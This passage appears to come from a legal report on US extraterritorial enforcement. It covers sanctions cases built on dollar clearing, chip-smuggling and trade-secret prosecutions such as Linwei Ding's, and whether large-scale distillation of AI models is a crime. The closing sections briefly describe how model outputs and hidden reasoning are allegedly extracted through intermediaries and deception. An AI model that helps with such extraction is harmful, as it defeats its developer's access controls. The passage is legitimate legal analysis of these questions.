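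William Dodge defends American practice against some of China's criticisms, but he argues that none of the accepted grounds for regulating conduct abroad covers a deal that begins and ends outside the United States, because clearing the payment has no substantial effect there. He also thinks American courts should read IEEPA to respect international law, in which case the president may lack the power to punish such deals.

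The government's best argument for penalizing foreign companies over dollar payments is that the bank processing the payments, and its books, are in New York. That clearly justifies rules for the bank, but it is a weaker basis for fining a tobacco company in Mumbai, which may never have thought about its payments going through New York. Courts have rarely had the chance to consider this in civil cases because companies usually settle.

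Treasury may be losing interest for now in the theory that a payment in dollars is enough to give the United States jurisdiction. Abely and Anderson found 15 enforcement actions between President Trump's return to office and 15 May 2026, none of which relied on the dollar alone. All of them involved an American party or conduct on American soil.

### A Turkish banker and his bank

Criminal defendants have contested the theory more often. Mehmet Hakan Atilla was a deputy general manager of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that held oil money for Iran. US sanctions restricted what Iran could do with the money. Atilla and a wealthy client, Reza Zarrab, got it out by disguising the transfers as private trade and humanitarian aid, and Zarrab's companies then made international payments for Iran, some of them in dollars. A Manhattan jury convicted Atilla on five of six counts, and he served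 a 32-month sentence.

Prosecutors had offered the jury two ways to convict him under IEEPA. The first was the clearing theory, that he had conspired to export the services of American banks to Iran. The second was that he had conspired to avoid secondary sanctions, under which Treasury could have cut off Halkbank's American accounts for helping Iran.

In *United States v. Atilla* (2020), the Second Circuit accepted the clearing theory and rejected the evasion theory. The rules punish evasion of a prohibition, and a prohibition exists only after Treasury decides that a particular foreign bank's conduct warrants one. Treasury never made that decision about Halkbank, so Atilla did not commit evasion by hiding conduct that might have led to a prohibition.

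The judges upheld all of Atilla's convictions despite the mistake, including one for conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing Treasury's work. The same jury had convicted him of bank fraud, so the judges reasoned that it must have found that he agreed to move money out of American banks by deceit. TURBOFAC's *OFAC United States v. Atilla appeal*, a commentary for sanctions lawyers, points out that the decision undercuts a theory that Manhattan prosecutors had used several times.

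Atilla also argued that prosecutors had not proved he knew American banks would be involved, since an international payment need not pass through the United States. The judges thought the jury could infer that he knew, because he was in charge of Halkbank's relations with its American correspondent banks and had assured Treasury officials that the bank made no dollar transfers for Iran. This argument might work better for a server dealer who simply asks for payment by bank transfer.

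Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in 2019, accusing it of secretly moving $20 billion of restricted Iranian funds. The bank argued that, as an arm of the Turkish state, it was immune from prosecution. An appeals court disagreed, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court let that decision stand, clearing the way for a trial.

The case ended without a trial. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charges if Halkbank stayed out of transactions that benefit Iran and let a monitor review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and did not admit wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey's Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026), a prosecutor told the court that the agreement arose from diplomacy over Gaza, where Turkey had helped to secure a ceasefire. The judge dismissed the case on 17 June. Prosecutors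 had asked him to dismiss it with prejudice, which would bar them from bringing the charges again.

Zarrab, who had testified against Atilla, avoided a prison sentence in July. Atilla, a deputy manager, had served 32 months for the scheme, while the bank paid no penalty. The reasons for these outcomes had little to do with the strength of the evidence.

### Tobacco for North Korea

Jin Guanghua, a Chinese citizen, ran and half owned a group of companies that bought raw tobacco for North Korean cigarette makers. According to his indictment, he and his partners used front companies and false shipping records to hide North Korea's part in the trade, so that American banks unknowingly processed at least 310 payments worth about $74 million. Australian police arrested him in March 2023, and Australia extradited him in September 2024.

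Jin argued that American law did not reach him because he had only ordered transfers at foreign banks and had never contacted an American one. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected that argument in August 2025. She skipped the first step of the Supreme Court's two-step test, whether IEEPA applies abroad, and considered only whether the conduct the law focuses on took place in the United States. In this case that conduct was causing exports to North Korea. The exports were services that American banks provided from the United States, so the sanctions counts were a domestic application of the law.

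The judge also let the bank fraud count stand. Federal law makes people responsible for acts they willfully cause others to do, and Jin had allegedly caused foreign banks to pass false information to American ones. Jin also argued that the American banks had lost nothing because they had only moved dollars between customers' accounts. The judge disagreed, holding that a bank has a property interest in the money it holds and that under *Kousisis*, the 2025 bridge-painting case, receiving something of equal value in return is no defence.

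Jin did better on venue, the question of where a trial may take place. The Constitution generally requires a trial where the crime happened. Congress has allowed prosecutors to bring charges in Washington, D.C., for crimes that foreigners commit abroad, and the judge held that this covered the conspiracies Jin allegedly joined overseas. She also let the individual sanctions counts stand because OFAC, whose licence he should have sought, has its office there. But she dismissed five money laundering counts because the crime in those counts was moving money, which had passed through American banks in places such as New York and California but not through Washington.

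All of this assumed that the allegations were true, and prosecutors had great trouble proving them. The first trial ended in October 2025 without a verdict. At the second, in April 2026, jurors acquitted Jin of conspiracy to commit bank fraud and could not agree on the other charges. In June he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to defraud the United States and was sentenced to 48 months, with credit for time served. Willkie's *Chinese national pleads guilty for role in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) notes that his three co-defendants, a North Korean banker and two Chinese citizens, have never been arrested.

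The Manhattan server defendants also face the count that finally produced a conviction. Prosecutors can prove it without showing that a bank lost property or that a payment was an export.

### Huawei, HSBC and Meng Wanzhou

According to prosecutors, the Huawei case began with a Chinese executive's lie to a British bank in Hong Kong. Huawei described Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran, as an independent partner. Prosecutors said Huawei controlled it, and the judge later wrote that it had "operated as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary", Techstrong.it reported.

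After press reports raised questions about Skycom, HSBC asked for an explanation. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, met an HSBC executive in August 2013 and reassured him with a slide presentation. HSBC had particular reason to care because eight months earlier it had agreed to pay the United States $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions failures, and it was still under supervision.

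More than $100 million connected to Skycom went through the American financial system. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the payments were exports of banking services to Iran, as in *Atilla*, and that the false description of Skycom defrauded the bank that handled them.

Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the United States. Canada could extradite her only if her alleged conduct was also a crime there, and it had lifted most of its own sanctions on Iran by then. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about sanctions, and that HSBC would have faced no risk under Canadian law.

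In May 2020 Heather Holmes, a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, ruled against Meng. Fraud in Canada requires dishonesty that causes a loss or the risk of one, and Meng had allegedly put HSBC at risk by lying to it. American sanctions helped explain that risk, but the alleged offence was fraud, not a breach of sanctions. Holmes thought the defence's approach would seriously limit Canada's ability to help other countries with fraud cases.

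The ruling is a useful precedent for prosecutors who want to extradite chip dealers for lying to a bank or a seller, but it was only one stage of the case. Meng's lawyers also argued that the United States had no legitimate basis for prosecuting a Chinese citizen over statements to a British bank in Hong Kong, and Holmes had not made a final decision on extradition when a political settlement ended the proceedings.

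In September 2021 Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement. She acknowledged that some of what she had told HSBC was untrue but did not plead guilty, and she flew home the same day. China released Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, two Canadians it had detained days after her arrest. The American charges against her were dismissed in 2022.

The case against Huawei itself went to trial in Brooklyn in September 2026. Prosecutors told jurors that a top executive's deal with the government would seal Huawei's fate, according to Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told*. They were apparently referring to Meng's agreement. On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets, according to Freifeld (2026), *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over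 Iran business*. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiring to obstruct justice.

Huawei says it will appeal. The appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which requires the use of American wires to be a core component of the fraud. Huawei could argue that the scheme centred on a conversation in Hong Kong. Prosecutors could reply that the scheme's purpose was to keep dollars flowing through American banks, which seems the better argument.

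Huawei's sentencing is set for September 2027. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the penalties could run to billions of dollars. No individual stood trial. Huawei sells little in the United States, so collecting a large fine may be difficult.

The case also matters for AI because Huawei now makes the Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said the verdict would probably strengthen Beijing's support for the company (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and losing access to American technology has probably affected it more than any fine could.

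### Money laundering charges in chip cases

Chip smugglers rarely deal with sanctioned parties, so prosecutors who want to bring charges over the payments usually use the money laundering statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1956. In the Tampa chip case, they rely on the statute's ban on sending money into the United States to promote a crime such as smuggling.

Congress stated how far the statute reaches abroad in § 1956(f). It covers conduct outside the United States if two conditions hold:

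- The defendant is a US citizen, or the conduct of a defendant who is not a citizen takes place partly in the United States.
- The transaction, or a series of related ones, involves more than $10,000.

That satisfies the first step of the Supreme Court's test, so judges do not have to identify the statute's focus. The remaining dispute is about what counts as conduct "in part" in the United States. In *United States v. Rafoi* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reinstated money laundering charges against a Swiss wealth manager. Judge Kenneth Hoyt, who now has the Houston chip case, had dismissed them partly because she had acted abroad.

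The provision could apply to the $1.5 million transfer from Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company in that case, to Alan Hao Hsu in Texas. If whoever sent the money knew that Hsu would use it to smuggle chips, the transfer itself could be laundering, even though BIS agents intercepted the first batch. Prosecutors would not need to show that the sender had lied to anybody, but they would need evidence of what the sender knew, which is hard to get from a company in Hong Kong.

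Laundering carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for smuggling, and the government can confiscate money and property involved in the offence. Prosecutors have the same advantages against defendants who live in the United States, as in the Tampa case, where they did not need § 1956(f).

### Penalties without a trial

Treasury can also act against a foreign company without going to court. When it blocks a company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and stop dealing with it. The same applies to any business at least half owned by blocked parties. Officials need only a reasonable basis for the decision. The company can sue, but judges defer heavily to the government on national security.

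Blocking a company is much harsher than putting it on the Entity List, which restricts supplies of goods and technology to the company but does not stop it from paying its bills in dollars. A blocked company loses access to dollar clearing, and foreign banks often stop serving it too because they fear losing their own accounts at American banks.

Secondary sanctions make use of that fear by threatening to cut foreign banks off from American ones. In 2012 Treasury barred China's Bank of Kunlun from holding accounts at American banks because it had done business with sanctioned Iranian banks. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to do the same to foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russian customers. *Atilla* does not weaken this power, since Treasury can cut off a bank without accusing it of a crime.

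IEEPA is broad enough for the United States to use against Chinese AI companies, and a law signed in January 2023 separately authorises sanctions on foreigners who profit from serious trade secret theft. But there is no public record of a full block on a leading Chinese AI developer, or on any intermediary accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, and Huawei are both on the Entity List, and Americans may not buy Huawei's securities. SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, has been under a similar investment ban since 2021.

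Treasury has blocked traders in Hong Kong and mainland China for supplying electronics to Russia, and in 2022 it blocked Sberbank, the Russian bank that develops the GigaChat language models. It imposed these sanctions because of the war in Ukraine, not AI.

The restraint is probably deliberate. Blocking a company the size of Alibaba would hurt American investors and customers, and China would almost certainly retaliate. The Entity List already restricts the supply of chips, which is Washington's main goal. A small broker would be a much easier target, and a block would penalize it even while its owners stay in China, where American prosecutors can't reach them.

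### Paying without New York

A buyer and seller can avoid dollar clearing by paying in another currency. A payment in renminbi can settle through China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) without going through an American bank. Hong Kong also has a system for settling dollar payments locally. Cryptocurrency payments, including those in stablecoins pegged to the dollar, do not need a correspondent bank. In a 2022 Brooklyn case, prosecutors alleged that a network buying American electronics for Russia had paid partly in cryptocurrency.

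Stablecoins offer only a partial escape from sanctions, because the company that issues a token can usually freeze it. Tether, the largest issuer, has frozen tokens at the request of American investigators. OFAC's biggest settlement in Abely and Anderson's data was with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paid $969 million. OFAC did not need the dollar theory in that case, because Binance had American customers.

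China has moved much of its cross-border business out of the dollar. By 2024 more than half of its cross-border payments were in renminbi, up from almost none in 2010, although the share for trade in goods was a little over a quarter. CIPS, China's renminbi payment system, handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) that year. New York's main private clearing system handles that much in about three weeks.

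Elsewhere the dollar has lost little ground. The Bank for International Settlements found in April 2025 that the dollar was on one side of 89% of all foreign exchange trades, while the renminbi was on one side of 8.5%. European governments had a strong motive to find an alternative to the dollar after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

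So the feared damage to the dollar's standing has been modest so far. The shift away from the dollar matters more for chip enforcement, because China has moved furthest. Smugglers who buy from an American manufacturer will normally have to pay in dollars, but in those cases prosecutors can already base jurisdiction on the American seller and product. When a dealer in Malaysia resells the same servers to Shenzhen, the buyer can easily pay in renminbi. The United States then can't use a dollar payment to claim jurisdiction over the kind of sale it already has the most trouble reaching.

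## Trade secret theft and the copying of AI models

An American company can lose AI technology when an engineer leaves with its design documents, or when a competitor puts millions of questions to its model and trains another model on the answers. Congress made the engineer's conduct a federal crime in 1996, but whether the competitor commits any crime is unsettled.

### The Economic Espionage Act

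The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects trade secrets. Information qualifies if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Chip layouts, source code and the weights of an unpublished model can all meet that test.

Section 1832 covers theft for commercial gain. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intended it to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Section 1831 covers theft that helps a foreign state, which the Act calls economic espionage. Here prosecutors do not have to prove economic benefit or harm to the owner, but they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality, or agent.

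Both offences cover copying, downloading or uploading a secret without permission, and knowingly receiving a stolen one, so a thief can be guilty without ever using the secret. They also cover attempts and conspiracies.

Section 1837 extends the Act to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Because Congress expressly covered foreign conduct, a court can stop at the first step of the Supreme Court's test. The remaining dispute is over how much must happen in the United States.

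### Malaysian files and American trade shows

The leading case concerns two-way radios. In 2008 Hytera, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, hired three engineers from the Malaysian office of Motorola Solutions, an American company. The engineers brought thousands of confidential Motorola files, including source code. Hytera used the files to develop digital radios functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's and sold them around the world for years.

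In 2016 Congress let trade secret owners sue under federal law, and Motorola sued in Chicago the following year. A jury awarded it $764.6 million in 2020, and the trial judge cut the award to $543.7 million.

Hytera argued on appeal that American law did not reach its foreign sales. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that section 1837 applies to civil suits as well as prosecutions because Congress placed the provisions for both in the same chapter of the US Code. The judges held that marketing a product built on a stolen secret is a use of the secret, so Hytera committed an act in furtherance of the offense in the United States when it promoted its radios at trade shows there. Motorola could therefore claim the profits Hytera made from the theft anywhere in the world.

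The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and another $271.6 million in exemplary damages, which punish willful theft and can be up to twice the compensation. Copyright law has no equivalent of section 1837, and Motorola could not prove that anyone had copied its code inside the United States, so the court sent the copyright award back to the trial court to remove the foreign sales from it.

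So a company that steals trade secrets in Malaysia, builds the product in China and sells it in Europe can owe an American rival its European profits because it also demonstrated the product at an American trade show. Hytera's lawyers thought this stretched the law too far, but section 1837 does seem to mean this. The promotion at the trade shows was itself misuse of the secrets, so the decision leaves open whether a lesser act, such as an email to an American supplier, would be enough.

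The same words apply in prosecutions. Suppose a company in Shanghai built an AI data centre in Malaysia from stolen American designs and rented some of its capacity to one customer in Texas. Prosecutors could argue that the Texas contract was an act in furtherance, and that the Act therefore covered the whole scheme.

Collecting the money from a foreign company is harder than winning it. Hytera went to court in China over the same dispute, and in April 2024 the Chicago judge ordered it to stop selling two-way radios worldwide and to pay $1 million a day until it withdrew the Chinese case. The appeals court suspended the order within weeks. In January 2025, Hytera pleaded guilty in a criminal case to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

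### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

In the best-known AI case under the Act, the defendant worked in California, so prosecutors did not need section 1837. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying text from confidential documents into a notes application on his work laptop in May 2022. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

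Within a month, Rongshu, a start-up in China, had offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He pitched it to investors in Beijing that November. A company document from the same week mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at the Google office so that he appeared to be at work.

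Google learned of the investor pitch at the end of December, after Ding had resigned. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight. Agents arrested him that March.

After an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets and other confidential material about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages. An FBI official said his was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

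Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That is a weak defence to theft, which depends on what the defendant intended when he took the material. In June Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

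### Profiting from China or benefiting it

Chhabria had refused to dismiss the espionage counts before trial, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) describes. Ding had argued that espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor the theft, or at least to receive the secret. The judge read section 1831 as requiring neither, and found that the "benefit" to the foreign government can be strategic, tactical or reputational.

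But Chhabria also warned prosecutors that showing Ding knew of China's AI plans would not be enough. They had to show that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, as opposed to China as a country or his own finances. Chhabria called the idea that Ding meant to help the state "dubious". At a hearing that spring, he had said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

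Prosecutors presented the jury with a theft that took place between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding uploaded the files. The problem was that their evidence of his interest in state customers came from September 2023 and later. It included an internal memo about selling to government agencies and universities, and an application to a Shanghai talent programme in which Ding promised to help China reach an international level of computing power.

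Prosecutors tried to close the gap in two ways, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that jurors could infer that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from the start, but Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer his intent in the spring from events in the autumn. They also argued that Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when the state connections did exist, was part of the same crime. The judge replied that the theft was already complete by then, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft.

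Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He wrote that even the late evidence showed only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Nothing indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand the secrets to an official. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

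Chhabria's point about dates is stronger than his point about money. A defendant must have the guilty intent when he commits the crime, so evidence from September does little to prove intent during uploads that ended in April. But a government that buys a supercomputer benefits from it, even if the seller cares only about the price. Under Chhabria's own broad reading of "benefit", a thief who knows he will sell the result to the state arguably knows that the state will benefit.

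The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also accepted similar evidence in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), when it upheld a conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, had started two businesses in China in a field that a Chinese five-year plan promoted. The court held that intent alone can establish guilt, whether or not a foreign government gains anything.

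In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe that a defendant's incompetence can weaken the proof of his intent. A better organised thief who signed a government contract before copying anything would be easier to convict.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. News reports differ on whether he was fined $2,500 or $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years in prison.

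Both sides have appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was challenging his conviction, and the government is seeking to restore the jury's espionage verdict. Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can when a judge has overruled a jury's guilty verdict, because the appeals court can restore it without a second trial. If the Ninth Circuit does so, Ding will face a new sentencing for the more serious crime.

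### A state-owned company on trial

Ding was an individual within easy reach of the FBI, but the Justice Department's attempt to convict a Chinese state-owned company took much longer and failed. In 2012, prosecutors charged Pangang Group and three subsidiaries, accusing them of buying DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Walter Liew, the California engineer who supplied it, received 15 years in prison in 2014.

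The case against them stalled for years over how to deliver a summons. American courts ruled that serving an affiliate in the United States was not enough, which helped prompt a 2016 change to the federal rules on serving foreign organisations. Pangang then claimed immunity as part of the Chinese state. It lost twice in the Ninth Circuit, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

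Its immunity claim showed a difference between two statutes. The Economic Espionage Act defines an instrumentality as any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, while the law on foreign states' immunity requires direct majority ownership. Stealing trade secrets to help a company tied to the Chinese government can therefore count as economic espionage even if the company doesn't share that government's immunity.

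The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. The case ended without a verdict after 14 years, but the department's victories on service and immunity will help it in future cases.

A Brooklyn jury did convict Huawei in November of conspiring to steal trade secrets, among other crimes, but Huawei had American subsidiaries and hired American lawyers to fight the charges. A company with no American presence can ignore the summons, and the trial would then have no defendant, though the company's lawyers might advise its managers not to travel.

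### Sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

The State Department can impose sanctions without a prosecution. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed on 5 January 2023. One of the four is MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a start-up programme and gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The other three are investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus.

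Under the Act, the president identifies foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have happened on or after the day the law took effect, and must have contributed to, or be reasonably likely to result in, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president can also name anyone who gave significant financial, material or technological support to the theft, companies that a named party owns or controls, and the chief executives and directors of named companies.

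Officials must punish any entity they name under the Act unless the president issues a waiver, but they have a lot of choice about how. The text published by GovInfo requires them to impose at least five penalties from a list. These include blocking the entity's property, adding it to the Entity List, banning large loans to it from American banks, excluding it from US government contracts and barring American investment in it.

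Treasury put Ding's company and its backers, five entities in all, on its list for non-blocking sanctions. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that investors have until 19 January 2027 to complete some wind-down transactions. These restrictions could hurt a venture capital firm that wants American investors, but they probably make little difference to a start-up whose founder has a prison sentence.

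No judge or jury decided any of this, and the entities could sue only after the penalties had taken effect. A trial would have raised difficult questions. Prosecutors said that Ding began uploading files in May 2022, but the Act does not cover anything he took before January 2023. His lawyer said he never used the files. If so, it is unclear what Zhisuan gained from them, though officials could reply that a company engages in a theft when its founder commits it to benefit the company.

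The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that, according to the State Department, Ding claimed experience with Google's internal systems when he applied to MiraclePlus's programme. Many engineers make such claims honestly, and nothing in that account indicates that the firm knew about the stolen documents. Its knowledge may not matter legally, because the word "knowingly" appears in the Act's test for those who commit or benefit from a theft but not in its test for those who support one.

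The government reached abroad in the Ding affair through these sanctions. Ding's trial was a domestic prosecution, as agents had arrested him in California for copying files there. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had "engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft. Because the Act covers theft for anybody's benefit, that finding required no evidence about the Chinese government, the issue on which the espionage case had failed.

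The United States first used the Act in February 2026, when it imposed sanctions on Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian who trades in software exploits, and two of his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions are attractive because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when thieves or their customers are overseas, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) notes.

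### The accusation against six Chinese laboratories

Ding's files described how Google builds the machines that train AI. A competitor may be able to get much of what it wants from the finished model instead, through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most American AI companies forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model.

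On 8 September 2026 the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their publication, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

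The companies allegedly used intermediaries to hide their identities and locations, because the American developers restrict access from China. They also allegedly shared subscriptions and spread their requests over many providers so that no single company would notice the volume.

No court has tested these claims, and a defence lawyer could challenge some of the details. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The models that Moonshot allegedly copied include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. Neither point disproves the broader accusation, and the agencies may have unpublished evidence to support it, but a prosecutor would have to prove it for each model and account.

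Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that the advisory came out as the administration prepared for a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. The advisory's three immediate recommendations are all for American AI companies, which it says should detect suspicious use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with one another.

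### Is distillation a crime?

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai wants to improve its AI model. It opens accounts with an AI company in San Francisco through a reseller in Singapore, giving a false name and promising not to train a competing model. It pays the list price for five billion tokens of answers from the company's model and trains its own model on them.

Trade secret law seems the natural place to look, and jurisdiction would be easy to establish. If the questions arrived at servers in the United States, an act in furtherance of the offense took place there. By the reasoning of the Hytera case, the laboratory's sales of its improved model to American customers would also be such an act.

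It is hard to say what the secret was. The laboratory never saw the model's weights, which are secret. It did get the model's answers, but the company sells those to anyone who opens an account, usually without asking the customer to keep them confidential, so they are not secret. The Supreme Court wrote in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that trade secret law does not prevent reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. Congress said the same for civil suits in 2016. The laboratory would say that it bought a product and studied it.

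Prosecutors could answer with *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the appeals court for Florida and Georgia considered a database of life insurance prices. Anyone could look up a quote on the owner's website, but the defendants' hacker used a program to collect more than 43 million. The court held that this could be theft of a trade secret even though each quote was public, because no human customer could have gathered so many. Five billion tokens of answers are likewise far more than any person could read.

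The analogy is imperfect, because Compulife's competitors ended up with a large part of the database itself, whereas the laboratory in Shanghai ends up with a new model that behaves somewhat like the original. A model's capability is not obviously information that an owner can keep secret, and a court that accepted the theory would have to explain how distillation differs from ordinary reverse engineering.

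Prosecutors would have a much stronger case over a model's hidden reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text that customers see only in summary or not at all. That text is confidential, and it is valuable to competitors as training material. The agencies accuse some of the Chinese companies of extracting reasoning. If a customer tricked a model into revealing reasoning that its developer had tried to conceal, prosecutors could point to a specific secret and to the deception used to obtain it.

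An economic espionage charge would add little. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, but section 1831 requires that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit the government. After the Ding ruling, a prosecutor would need evidence that the laboratory had the state in mind while collecting the answers and wanted to do more than sell the state a product.

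The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their access. Congress extended it to computers abroad that affect American commerce, so the Act would apply even if the San Francisco company had answered from a data centre in Tokyo.

But the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court overturned his conviction because he was entitled to use the database, even though he had used it for a forbidden purpose. The majority worried that any other reading would make criminals of millions of people who break a website's terms of use. A laboratory with a working, paid account can similarly argue that it was entitled to ask questions, even if it broke its promises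 about how it would use the answers.

That argument weakens once the company has told the laboratory to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a site's terms is not a violation by itself. It still found a violation because Power kept going after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop, and got around Facebook's technical blocks. A Chinese laboratory that returned under another name after the company had closed its accounts would be in much the same position. A laboratory that the company had never noticed would not be, unless a court treated a general block on users in China as notice to each of them.

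Wire fraud may fit the Shanghai case best, because the laboratory lied to get what it wanted. Paying the full price is no defence after *Kousisis*. The scheme consists of the questions and answers, so if they crossed into the United States, the use of American wires would be a core component of it. Prosecutors also would not need to identify a trade secret.

Prosecutors would need to identify property that the company gave up. The model's answers resemble the servers in a chip case because the company makes and sells them and would have refused to sell them to this buyer. The defence would reply that the company lost only control over how a customer used the answers after buying them, and that a right to control is not property under *Ciminelli*. AI companies commonly assign their rights in the output to the customer, and text written by a machine may not have a copyright owner, since American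 courts require a human author. Prosecutors could respond that the company also gave up expensive computing time. No appeals court has decided whether that is enough in a case of this kind.

Materiality would depend on what the lie was about. A false statement about nationality or ownership matters a great deal to a company like Anthropic, which since September 2025 has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. A promise not to train a competing model is a weaker basis because it is one clause among many in terms that customers click through. Breaking a contract is not a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that the laboratory never intended to keep the promise when it made it. They would also have to persuade a judge that their theory does not cover people who lie about their location to watch a film.

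The San Francisco company could sue for breach of contract without proving any of this. But its contract might be with the reseller in Singapore, and closing the accounts would be quicker.

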